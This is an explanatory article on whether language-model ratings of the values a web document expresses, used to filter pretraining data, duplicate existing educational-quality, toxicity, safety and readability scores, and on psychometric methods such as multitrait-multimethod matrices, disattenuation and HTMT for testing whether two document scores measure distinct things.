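# Do document value scores measure anything that educational-quality, toxicity and readability scores do not?

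## What is a document value score, and where should it disagree with other scores?

A document value score is a number that rates a piece of text for the values it expresses or demonstrates, under a written rubric or a constitution (a list of principles). Researchers have proposed using such scores to choose the text a language model learns from. In this practice, known as value filtering, developers would drop low-scoring documents, use them less, or repeat high-scoring ones. Developers already score documents for usefulness for teaching, toxicity and reading difficulty, among other things. If a value score mostly reproduces those ratings, value filtering adds little to the filters now in use.

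### How a document gets its score

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. It gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when developers adjust it to better predict an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2007. Its April 2024 crawl held 2.7 billion pages. Raw web text is full of menus, gibberish and duplicates, so developers filter it. They have to use software to judge the text because there is far too much for people to read.

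In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) cleaned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, and then created FineWeb-Edu by selecting the pages that would be useful for teaching. The same method could produce a value score with only the rubric changed.

They first wrote the rubric. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, and a second for touching on matters pertinent to education, even if it is disorganized. It earns a third for coherent text that introduces ideas from school curricula, a fourth for resembling a textbook chapter in a clear and consistent style, and a fifth for being outstanding material for primary or grade school. The team aimed the rubric at young pupils so that highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers, would not crowd out everything else. The rubric rewards clear,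 easy writing as well as useful content, but no point depends on whether the page is decent or true.

Next, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rated 460,000 randomly chosen pages. For each page, it wrote a justification of up to 100 words and gave a total score from 0 to 5. *FineWeb*, a longer web report by Hugging Face, the company behind the dataset, adds that the team also tried two Mixtral models and a jury of all three, and found Llama 3 alone the most reliable. The score is therefore based on one model's ratings of how educational a page is.

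Running a model of that size over 15 trillion tokens would cost too much, so the team trained a smaller classifier to imitate its ratings. An embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers that summarize its content. The team then fitted a linear regression from those numbers to Llama's ratings on 410,000 pages and tested it on 50,000 others. With the cut-off at 3, the classifier reached an F1 of 82%. F1 combines precision P (the share of accepted pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher) with recall R (the share of pages Llama had rated 3 or higher that the classifier accepted), as 2PR/(P + R). If precision and recall were equal, about 18 of every 100 accepted pages would be ones Llama had rated below 3, and the classifier would miss about 18 of every 100 that Llama had rated 3 or higher. The test treated Llama's ratings as correct, so the 82% measures how well the classifier copies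 Llama, not whether teachers would agree with either.

Scoring all of FineWeb then took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or above removed 92% of the dataset and left 1.3 trillion tokens. The threshold was a judgment call, since Hugging Face found that a higher one helped on tests of knowledge and reasoning but hurt on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. It also released a version with a threshold of 2, which has 5.4 trillion tokens. When Penedo and colleagues compared small models trained on 350 billion tokens each, filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and from 46% to 57% on the science questions of ARC. It also shifted the mix of subjects toward education and history and away from business, entertainment and travel. Filtering for one attribute therefore changed others, and a value filter could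 easily do the same.

Developers still work this way. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes scoring 322 million documents with a 4-billion-parameter model. The model rated each 512-token chunk, and a document's score was the average over its chunks. Three thresholds applied together kept 16% of the documents. Averaging does little harm when scoring educational quality, but one vile paragraph in a long, otherwise bland article would barely change a value score computed this way.

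### The scores that already exist

Any established score that a value score might duplicate is a comparison score here. There are six.

An **educational-quality** score rates how useful a document is for teaching, usually from 0 to 5. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is the standard example. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) uses an older text-quality classifier, borrowed from Google's PaLM and GLaM models. It separates text that resembles Wikipedia and books from everything else, based only on which words occur, so it can favor a page that isn't useful for teaching.

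**Toxicity.** A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of whether a text is insulting, profane, threatening or hateful. Researchers have often used Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that returns a number from 0 to 1. Jigsaw trained it on forum comments that people had marked for obscenity, insults, threats and hostility toward identity groups. Discourse, which makes forum software, quotes Jigsaw's definition of "toxic" as a rude or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. That definition is about conversation, but developers have also applied the scores to whole documents. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 29 papers that used the service to filter pretraining text. Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so new comparisons will need a different toxicity scorer.

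**Safety.** A safety score rates how harmful a document's content is, including dangerous advice, fraud and disinformation as well as abuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a GPT-4-family model rate pages from 0 (safe) to 5, then trained a small classifier on the ratings. They used the same sample of FineWeb that was used to train the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

**Readability.** This one is a formula and needs no training. The Flesch–Kincaid test assigns a US school grade:

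grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Meaning plays no part in it. Shuffle the words inside every sentence and the grade stays the same.

**Sentiment.** A sentiment classifier scores the overall tone of a text from negative to positive. It responds to mood, so an angry protest against cruelty gets a negative score.

**Formality.** A formality score rates how casual or formal a text is. Recent versions are classifiers trained on people's ratings of sentences. Older versions count parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, articles and prepositions raise the score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. Longpre and colleagues measured toxicity, text quality, readability and sentiment for the documents in two large corpora, but not formality.

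Some scorers now return many ratings in one pass, 18 per document in the case of *propella-1* (2026).

### What goes by the name of value scoring

The definition at the top best fits methods in which someone writes down principles and a model rates text against them. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a course project published online, proposes having a language model estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely a passage is to show behavior the user wants to avoid, such as deception. Passages that score above a high threshold would be removed, and those between that and a lower threshold would be rewritten. The post estimates that this would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3. Its author did not train a model to test the idea.

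Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, would do this to an entire corpus and then repeat it. Train a model Mₙ on the corpus Cₙ, have that model score every document d against a constitution φ, keep the documents that fall below a harm threshold τ, and start again:

Cₙ₊₁ = { d in Cₙ : Score(Mₙ, d, φ) < τ }

Each round only removes documents, so the process must eventually settle, but the resulting corpus may not be good. Young concedes that a vague constitution produces a corpus with the same flaws. Young also sketches a gentler variant in which the model compares two documents, picks the one that better exemplifies content a model should learn from, and samples the frequent winners more often. That wording could produce just another educational-quality score, because unless the constitution is quite specific, a good algebra lesson is as worth learning from as a story about courage.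 Young's paper is a position paper and reports no experiments.

Anthropic has run a scorer of this kind. It prompted a language model to flag documents that violated a written constitution, whose principles covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content.

Another line of work takes its labels from psychology, drawing on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values and on Moral Foundations Theory (*Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, 2026). Schwartz's refined scheme has 19 values, such as tradition and humility, arranged in a circle so that neighbors are compatible and opposites conflict. The categories in Moral Foundations Theory are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Such labels record which values a text expresses, but not whether more of them would be desirable, so a developer who wants to filter with them has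 to choose a target. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes converting each document to a point in Schwartz's space, keeping documents within a set distance of the desired profile, and training less often on those that point in the opposite direction. The method is meant for additional pretraining of an existing model, and only where corrections that take fewer resources have failed.

Researchers have applied psychological labels at scale to social media, though not to pretraining corpora. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier classifier that other researchers applied to 11.4 million Reddit comments. In their own study, 1,079 people rated 5,211 posts from X for Schwartz's values, but agreed with one another only weakly. Labels from an off-the-shelf GPT model matched the raters' even less closely. For example, everyone thought that a post reading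 "Not all disabilities are visible!" expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) labeled a whole pretraining corpus for how its texts depict AI systems. Their two-stage blocklist flagged 9.30% of the data, either for discussing AI or for mentioning intelligent non-human entities in a negative light. This is closer to a topic label than to a value rating, because the first stage targets AI discourse in general, including admiring essays about trustworthy machines.

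In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) come closest to making moral judgments across a corpus. They ran the safety classifier from Maini and colleagues over about 500 million documents. A language model then wrote a short first-person reflection, based on a constitution, on every document that scored 3 or more and on a benign sample of equal size, together about a tenth of all documents. An earlier post on the same project, also titled *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Jiao and colleagues), lists the constitution's six domains as dignity and rights, harm and safety, honesty, relationships, wellbeing, and governance and power. But the reflections are prose without scores, and the existing safety score determined which documents counted as harmful.

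None of these projects has given every document in a pretraining corpus a broad value rating, let alone published those ratings alongside all six comparison scores. Most of the evidence on whether value scores measure something different therefore comes by analogy from scores that resemble them in some respect.

### Where a distinct score has to part from the others

A value score can correlate with the other scores and still measure something they do not. Good values and good teaching may well go together in real text, since people who write lessons for children seldom intend them to be cruel, and an accurate value score would reflect that. Low correlation would not prove much, because random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the other scores. The important test is whether the value score differs from another score on documents that have good values but do poorly on the other attribute,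 or the reverse.

Four invented documents illustrate where the scores should disagree. The first is a courteous, well-written essay arguing that some races are fit to rule others. The second is an account, with swearing in every line, by someone who stepped between a victim and an attacker. The third is an ordinary school chemistry lesson, and the fourth is a simple children's story in which a girl admits she broke a window. The ratings below are expectations based on the definitions, not measurements.

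| Score | Racist essay | Profane account | Chemistry lesson | Honesty story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Very low | High | None expressed | High |
| Educational quality (0–5) | 2–3 | 0–1 | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Toxicity | Low to middling | High | Near zero | Near zero |
| Safety (higher is more harmful) | High | Low to middling | Near zero | Near zero |
| Readability (school grade) | About 14 | About 5 | About 8 | About 4 |
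| Formality | High | Very low | Fairly high | Low |
| Sentiment | Neutral | Negative | Neutral | Mildly positive |

The racist essay could pass a filtering pipeline because many of its scores resemble those of a good document. With sentences of 25 words and 1.7 syllables per word, it has a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 14.2, which is college level. If it is presented as history, it could get two or three points under the FineWeb-Edu rubric, which rewards coherence and curricular subject matter. Perspective's training included hostility toward identity groups, so it might give the essay a somewhat higher toxicity score, but the essay contains none of the insults, threats or obscenities common in abusive forum comments. Of the six comparison scores, only the safety score should clearly agree with the value score.

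The profane account is the reverse case. A toxicity filter would remove it, and so would the original filter for C4, a widely used web dataset, which removed any page containing a word from a list of bad words. Its value rating should be high if the rubric concerns conduct. If the constitution also includes civility, the rating should drop, but then the score has some overlap with toxicity by design. Filtering does cause losses of this general kind. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models, tested the filtering strategies they found, and concluded that filters meant to reduce harm also make groups vulnerable to discrimination more underrepresented in the data.

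The honesty story is most useful when compared with the essay. The story averages ten words a sentence and 1.3 syllables a word, which gives it a reading level of grade 3.7. The essay scores much higher on formality and reading level, and the two may tie on educational quality. A value score has to rank the story far above the essay. A scorer that treats polished writing as evidence of good values will rank the essay higher, or at least score the two much closer together than it should.

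A value score is hardest to distinguish from a safety score. A safety score already rates the essay as harmful, and it should give the profane account only a mild penalty. The two scores should differ on harmless documents, such as the honesty story and the chemistry lesson, which both get a safety score near zero. A value score that cannot separate those two cannot distinguish good documents from merely harmless ones, and it would be hard to say what it adds to a safety score.

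A value score also has to give a number to pages that express no clear value, such as the chemistry lesson. A great many web pages are like this, including timetables, product listings and software manuals. On an additive scale like FineWeb-Edu's, a page that earns no points for good values gets 0, so the lesson scores the same as the racist essay. On a scale that measures only bad behavior, such as the 0-to-100 rating in *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, 0 means no bad behavior, so the lesson and the honesty story both get 0.

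How a value scorer treats neutral pages can create or remove a correlation between value and educational quality. Take an invented corpus of 1,000 pages: 400 neutral lessons with an educational-quality score of 4, 400 neutral sales pages with a score of 1, and 200 pages that express clear values, half of them good and half bad, all with a score of 2. If the value scorer gives +1 to the good pages, −1 to the bad ones and 0 to the neutral ones, the correlation is zero. Now suppose the scorer has no way to answer "none" and gives the lessons +1 because they seem wholesome, but leaves the sales pages at 0. The correlation rises to 0.71, although the pages that express values keep the same value scores. If the scale counts only offenses, so that all but the 100 bad pages get +1, the correlation is 0.10.

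Existing work handles neutral text in different ways. In Minder and colleagues' project, the reflection on a benign document describes what the document does well or states that there is nothing to remark on. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) trains a moral-foundations classifier on data that includes a "thin morality" label, for text that involves some moral concern but fits no particular foundation. It codes this label as 0 on all five foundations, so a zero can mean either no moral content or moral content of an unlisted kind. A separate "no value expressed" answer would avoid some of this confusion if the scorer used it reliably, which is doubtful for models working from a prompt alone. Skórski (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that they miss moral content at a high rate even after careful prompting, so some of the pages they labelled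 neutral would in fact contain moral content.

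## How can one test whether two document scores measure different things?

The obvious test is to score the same few thousand documents for values and for educational quality, then correlate the two sets of scores. But a correlation of, say, 0.60 has several possible explanations. Pages with good values may also tend to be more educational. The same model may have given both ratings and tended to rate some pages higher on everything, whatever their values or educational quality. Or the two scores may measure a single attribute, with random error lowering a correlation that would otherwise be near 1. Psychologists faced this problem earlier with personality and intelligence tests, and most of the methods below come from their work.

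### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new measure should agree with other methods of measuring the same attribute (convergent validity) and should not correlate too highly with measures of other attributes (discriminant validity). They treated every score as a combination of a trait and a method. For a document score, the method is the scorer, including its prompt and any labels it learned from.

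If one scorer supplies both ratings, nobody can tell a real relation between the attributes from shared-method variance, such as the halo that *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures in models that grade essays. Separating them takes at least two attributes and two scorers. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of correlations between all the resulting scores, and Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for it:

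1. Ratings of the same attribute by different scorers should correlate well above zero. This is the condition for convergent validity, and the rest concern discriminant validity.
2. That correlation should be higher than any between different attributes from different scorers.
3. It should also be higher than any between different attributes from the same scorer.
4. The attributes should relate to one another in the same pattern, whichever scorers supply the numbers.

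Published tests rarely met all four. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, nearly as high as the reliabilities of those ratings (0.82 and 0.80). Peer-rated honesty correlated at only 0.12 with honesty on the word-association test. The ratings may have reflected little more than the children's general opinion of each classmate.

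A test of social intelligence failed in a way closer to how value scores may fail, by not measuring anything that existing scores don't. Three of its subtests covered memory for names and faces, sense of humor, and recognition of mental states. They had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another, but 0.33 with subtests of mental alertness that used a different kind of task. Campbell and Fiske found no support in the data for social intelligence as a separate dimension.

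### Two judges and two attributes

An invented example shows how to read a matrix. Two language models, judges A and B, each rate the same documents for value and for educational quality.

| | Value (A) | Education (A) | Value (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education (A) | 0.60 | | |
| Value (B) | 0.65 | 0.40 | |
| Education (B) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The two judges' value scores correlate at 0.65 and their education scores at 0.80, so both attributes converge. Both correlations are higher than the 0.40 between one judge's value score and the other judge's education score. They are also higher than the 0.60 between value and education within one judge, though for value the margin is only 0.05. In a sample of 200 documents, the 0.65 and the 0.60 would each have a standard error of about 0.04, so that margin could easily be due to chance. The condition about patterns can't be tested here, because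 two attributes have only one relation between them. Testing it would require a third score, such as toxicity.

So the matrix narrowly passes. The drop from 0.60 to 0.40 is more useful, because the two figures cover the same documents and attributes and differ only in whether one judge gave both ratings. If the scores are about equally reliable, the difference of 0.20 estimates the effect of sharing a judge.

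*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports real data with this layout. Language models from seven providers scored the question-and-answer sections of 1,946 corporate earnings calls on 13 constructs. The models agreed most about sentiment and innovation, and least about integrity and a measure of how specific the language was. Integrity is the closest of these to a value. Earnings calls are unusual text, but the result suggests that judges will agree less on value ratings than on sentiment ratings. That would make the condition above that value failed or passed by luck the hardest one to meet.

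Passing the test shows only that a score is distinct from the other attributes in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske noted that nobody can show a trait to be distinct from all others. They wrote that social poise is easy to tell from an interest in art, but it also has to differ from leadership. Likewise, a value score that is distinct from educational quality may still duplicate a safety score.

The scorers also need to be independent, which is a matter of degree. FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the Llama model it was trained to imitate hardly count as two methods. Models from different companies are a better pair, but they are trained on much of the same text and may share biases. Contreras (2026) found a hint of this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Each of 25 models described its own behavior on a questionnaire, and then 151 people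 and a panel of three language models rated what the models wrote. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the panel's ratings but only 0.18 with people's. With 25 models the evidence is thin, and Contreras treats it as suggestive, but it is still a good reason to make one of the scorers human.

Disagreement between judges can also be hard to interpret. One or both judges may be poor, or "value" may not be a single attribute. Two judges working from different constitutions may disagree for good reasons. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that researchers should often treat the method side of the matrix as meaningful rather than as noise.

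Marsh and colleagues also criticize the original conditions for lacking formal significance tests and for comparing raw correlations, which contain random error. They propose measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimating the correlations between the underlying variables, and testing each condition on those correlations. For document scores, the indicators could be several wordings of the same rubric.

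### Correcting for unreliability

Random error lowers the correlation between two scores, and a standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

Here r₁₂ is the observed correlation, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. In the invented example, we can use the agreement between judges as the reliability, which is 0.65 for value and 0.80 for education. Even if value and education were the same attribute, scores this noisy would correlate at only √(0.65 × 0.80) = 0.72. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.72 would therefore give 1 for identical attributes.

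Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, point out that a rule such as "redundant above 0.90", applied to raw correlations, can never detect redundancy unless both scores are very reliable. They define two measures as having discriminant validity if their correlation, corrected for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measures of distinct things.

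The corrected correlation between value and education is 0.60 / 0.72 = 0.83 within one judge and 0.40 / 0.72 = 0.56 across judges. Squaring these gives the share of variance in common, 69% within one judge and 31% across judges. A researcher who used a single judge would conclude that the value score is close to redundant, while one who took value from judge A and education from judge B would conclude that it is largely distinct.

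The cross-judge figure is the better one here. The formula assumes that the parts of the two scores that don't come from their attributes are unrelated. That assumption fails when the same judge gives both ratings, because a preference for long pages, for example, would affect both. Of the 0.60, 0.40 would remain with separate judges and 0.20 comes from sharing one, but the correction scales up both parts as if they reflected a real relation between the attributes.

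Even the corrected correlation of 0.55 may be too high. For example, if judges A and B both favored polished prose, and this added 0.10 to every correlation between their scores, then without it their value scores would correlate at 0.55, their education scores at 0.70, and one judge's value scores with the other's education scores at 0.30. The corrected correlation would then be 0.48.

The corrected correlation also depends on which kind of reliability goes into the formula. If judge A rated every document twice with the same prompt, its two sets of scores might correlate at 0.95, since a model usually gives a document similar scores each time. Using 0.95 for both attributes corrects the within-judge correlation from 0.60 to only 0.63, instead of 0.83. Repeated ratings capture random variation between runs but not the errors a judge makes consistently. A corrected correlation is therefore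 hard to interpret if the source of the reliabilities isn't reported.

When reliabilities are low, the correction can produce an impossible correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.60 with reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 becomes 1.10. In a milder case from Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own verbosity correlated at 0.40 with people's ratings, whose reliability was only 0.31, and the correction raised the correlation to 0.71. But the original 0.40 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.70, and the correction did not reduce that uncertainty.

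### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio and its cut-offs

Marketing researchers introduced another measure in 2015, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which needs only the table of correlations. It divides the average correlation between attributes by the typical correlation within them:

ratio = (mean correlation between attributes) / √(mean correlation within attribute 1 × mean correlation within attribute 2)

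In the example, the four correlations between value and education are 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.50. The ratio is 0.50 / 0.72 = 0.69. The usual cut-off is 0.85, or 0.90 for attributes that are close in meaning. A ratio above the cut-off fails to show that the scores are distinct. The example passes because 0.69 is well below both cut-offs.

Rönkkö and Cho proved that the ratio equals an older statistic, the corrected correlation between the averaged scores, if all the ratings being averaged are equally good. In the example, averaging the two judges' ratings gives a value score with a reliability of 0.79 and an education score with a reliability of 0.89. These averages correlate at 0.58, and 0.58 / √(0.79 × 0.89) is 0.69, the same as the ratio.

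The assumption of equally good ratings rarely holds. *HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021) relaxes it by using geometric means throughout the ratio, which requires every correlation to be positive. This version gives 0.68 here. Neither version corrects for the same judge scoring both attributes, because both mix within-judge and cross-judge correlations. With five judges who behaved just like A and B, only a fifth of the correlations between attributes would be within-judge, and the original ratio would fall from 0.69 to 0.61 even though the scores would be no more distinct than before.

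The cut-offs have drawn criticism too. Rönkkö and Cho argue that simulations cannot supply an ideal one, since the result depends largely on how the researcher sets up the simulation. In the studies they reviewed, researchers nearly always saw a problem with correlations above 0.90 and seldom saw one below 0.80, but they disagreed about values in between. One team accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at a corrected correlation of 0.83, while another called grit redundant with conscientiousness at 0.84.

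Two of their examples show that a correlation alone, high or low, cannot settle whether two scores measure different things. Biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population, yet they are different things with different causes. In the other example, one thermometer works only above freezing and another only below it, and each shows zero when the temperature is out of range. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about 0.45 in absolute value. Document scores can easily behave the same way. For example, a harm score that gives 0 to every harmless page and a virtue score that gives 0 to every page without a good deed might correlate weakly even if they covered the two halves of one scale from bad to good.

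Rönkkö and Cho suggest grading the problem by the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation, rather than using a single cut-off. Below 0.80 there is no evidence of a problem, from 0.80 to 0.90 the problem is marginal, from 0.90 to 1 it is moderate, and at 1 or above it is severe. On a large sample, where the interval is narrow, the invented value score would have a marginal problem within a judge and none across judges.

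These grades come from research on questionnaires, but a developer choosing a filter needs to know whether two scores would keep different documents. Suppose two scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.90, and that each filter keeps the better half of a corpus. The filters would still disagree about roughly one document in seven, which is a lot of text in a web corpus. Someone would have to read a sample of those documents to learn whether the disagreements reflect values or noise, because the correlation alone can't settle that.

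### Normalized mutual information for categories

Correlation needs numbers, or at least an order. Some document labels, such as subject or page type, have neither. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset of 24 trillion tokens that labels each web document in 12 categories, uses normalized mutual information instead:

NMI(X, Y) = 2 I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y))

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

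H(X) is the entropy of a set of labels, which measures how unpredictable they are. I(X; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other. The sum compares how often each pair of labels occurs with how often it would occur by chance. An NMI of 0 means the labels are independent, and 1 means each fully determines the other.

An NMI that looks negligible can go with a moderate correlation, so the cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.90 do not apply to NMI. For example, if a developer splits a value score and an educational-quality score at their medians, half the documents pass each. If 80% of documents get the same verdict from both, the correlation between the verdicts is 0.60. Each set of labels has an entropy of 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.28 bits, so the NMI is 0.28. If only 70% of verdicts match, the correlation is 0.40 and the NMI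 is 0.12.

NMI can detect relations that a correlation would miss, for instance if both very simple and very technical pages expressed few values. But it doesn't show direction, so it is 1 when one score is the exact reverse of the other, just as when the two are identical. It also depends on how many levels the labels have and where the developer draws the lines between them. In small samples, chance inflates it. Two unrelated six-level scores on 100 documents would have an NMI of about 0.07 on average.

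A more serious weakness of NMI, which correlation shares, is that noise in the labels lowers it, so two labels can look distinct even when they measure the same thing. To guard against this, *Essential-Web v1.0* separately checks whether different models assign the same labels, using a variant of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A low NMI between a value label and an educational label is evidence that they measure different things only if scorers also agree about the value label.

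### Why skewed scores call for ranks

Many document scores are skewed. For example, most web pages get a toxicity score near 0, and a few get a very high one. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is based on distances from the average, so a handful of extreme pages can determine the result. Spearman's rank correlation uses each score's rank instead of its value, so it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order. This makes it suitable for comparing scorers whose scales have no common unit. *Same Text, Different Numbers* reports both correlations for its seven providers.

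Pearson and rank correlations can differ greatly. In an invented corpus of 1,000 pages, suppose a toxicity score and a reversed value score are unrelated on 990 pages, where both fall between 0 and 0.1. The other ten pages are vile and get 1.0 on both. The Pearson correlation is about 0.92 and the rank correlation about 0.03. The rank correlation is the right description of nearly all of the corpus, where one score is almost useless for predicting the other.

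But a developer who only wants to remove the worst 1% would delete the same ten pages with either score. The value score is redundant for that purpose, and the rank correlation doesn't show this. So it makes sense to report both the rank correlation and the overlap between the documents each filter would remove at its actual threshold. Ties also make a rank correlation less informative, because a scorer that gives 0 to 95% of pages barely ranks them.

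Campbell and Fiske warned that a narrow range on an attribute lowers its correlations with other measures. Pages that have passed an educational filter are therefore a poor sample for testing whether a value score duplicates educational quality.

### Reliability figures for language-model judges

The correction for unreliability is only as good as the reliabilities in it, and these are easy to get wrong when the scorer is a language model. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested a statistic that many people would reach for first. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks the things being scored:

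KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of responses that satisfy item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. A value rubric with ten yes-or-no points would produce this kind of data.

Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist and a known correct verdict for every item. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its outputs were usable. The reliability coefficient KR-20 was 0.5223 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts, which contain no judging errors. The 0.52 therefore describes the set of answers rather than Haiku's reliability.

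This happens because the formula compares variation across items with variation across responses and has no term for the judge. Haiku got 4.72% of verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting an item that was absent. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. Haiku's errors clustered within particular questions and answers, which made its verdicts look more consistent and brought KR-20 back up to 0.52. In simulations with the same overall error rate, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality.

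KR-20 also depends on the corpus. A value rubric would get a higher KR-20 on a mixture of hate forums and charity newsletters than on a set of software manuals, even if the judge were equally accurate on both.

The choice of reliability estimate can change a corrected correlation substantially. Haiku's totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, so the two shared about 85% of their variance. Suppose two scores correlate at 0.40. If both have a reliability of 0.52, the corrected correlation is 0.77, and if both have a reliability of 0.85, it is 0.47. Both kinds of estimate are legitimate, but KR-20 includes error from the choice of checklist items, while the comparison with correct totals treats the checklist as fixed. A developer with a fixed rubric usually cares about the judge's errors on that rubric.

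Zhu found similar problems with two statistics for pass marks, which are relevant here because filters use thresholds. One of them, a dependability index, was only 0.54 to 0.68 for a judge that made no errors. The experiment covers one model and one artificial task. Because the correct statements appear word for word in the answers, the 4.72% error rate is probably lower than it would be on real documents. The argument about the missing judge term does not depend on that rate.

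Zhu recommends comparing the judge with known correct labels, or varying the wording of its instructions and measuring how much the scores change. Repeating the same prompt is not enough. Correct labels for values are hard to get, given how weakly Epstein and colleagues' raters agreed, so the practical ways to estimate reliability are to vary the wording, compare different models or average over many human raters.

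High reliability would still not show that the score measures values. The five scales in Contreras's questionnaire all had internal consistencies of at least 0.93, but their average correlation with people's ratings of how the models behaved was 0.09.

### Changing the document instead of the judge

All of these methods use unedited documents. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, instead test judges by editing the text. A valid judge should change its verdict when a small edit alters the relevant attribute, and keep it when an edit does not. Agreement alone does not show that a judge is valid, because judges can agree with one another, or with people, partly by responding to the same surface features. Across five public sets of labels, simple models that used only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels.

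The method is easy to apply to document scores. One can change just one sentence in the honesty story so that the girl blames her brother for the broken window and gets away with it. The value score should drop sharply, while reading level and educational quality should barely change. One can also rewrite the original story in stiff, formal prose, which should raise formality and reading level but not change the value score. If the value score changes after the formal rewrite but not after the girl's lie is added, it is measuring style, regardless of its correlations in a corpus.

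Editing a document shows which changes affect its score, but not how often real documents differ in those ways. A value score could pass every edit test, yet filtering by it could remove almost the same pages as filtering by educational quality if few pages in the corpus combine good teaching with bad values. Testing whether the remaining differences improve a trained model (incremental validity) requires training runs.

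## Do value scores repeat educational-quality scores?

There is no known published correlation between a value, ethics or moral-content score and an educational-quality score on the same web documents, though one may exist, perhaps in an appendix. The available evidence is indirect and comes from projects in which models rated the same documents on several qualities, such as writing style, reasoning and suitability for children. None of these projects rated documents for values. If models rated a well-made page higher on all of these qualities, similar models would probably give it a higher value score too. The projects suggest that models can rate these qualities separately, though less cleanly than the researchers tend to claim.

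### Can a model keep several ratings of one document apart?

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, had GPT-3.5 compare texts in pairs. Separate prompts asked which text had the more polished and beautiful style, which contained more facts and trivia, which had more educational value, and which took more expertise to understand. GPT-3.5 judged 250,000 pairs of snippets from SlimPajama, a training corpus that mixes web pages with books, Wikipedia, code and research papers. The team then trained a small model to give each text a score s on each quality, so that

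P(B beats A) = σ(s(B) − s(A))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability.

They report that GPT-3.5's judgments were "not strongly correlated between criteria". GPT-3.5 judged all four criteria, so any general bias toward certain texts would have raised the correlations. The scores also relate differently to a fifth measure, the probability that another language model, Llama-2-7B, assigns to a text. This probability had a rank correlation of 0.50 with writing style and −0.02 with required expertise, so the correlation between style and expertise cannot exceed 0.86.

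But the team chose these four qualities after trying others, partly because the four complemented one another. The *propella-1* developers also merged overlapping properties while writing the rubric for their model, which returns 18 ratings in one pass. The low correlations among the remaining attributes are therefore partly a result of how they were selected. Nobody chooses a value score for its independence from educational quality, so it could easily overlap with educational quality more than these attributes overlap with one another.

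The rating method also matters. Wettig and colleagues ranked ten documents by writing style and compared GPT-3.5's rankings with their own. GPT-3.5 ordered about 90% of pairs as they had when it compared documents two at a time (Kendall's tau of 0.79), and about 80% when it rated each document from 1 to 10 (tau of 0.61). Ten documents are very few, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. Still, many proposed value scorers rate one document at a time, and any extra noise from doing so would make their scores look more distinct from educational quality than they are.

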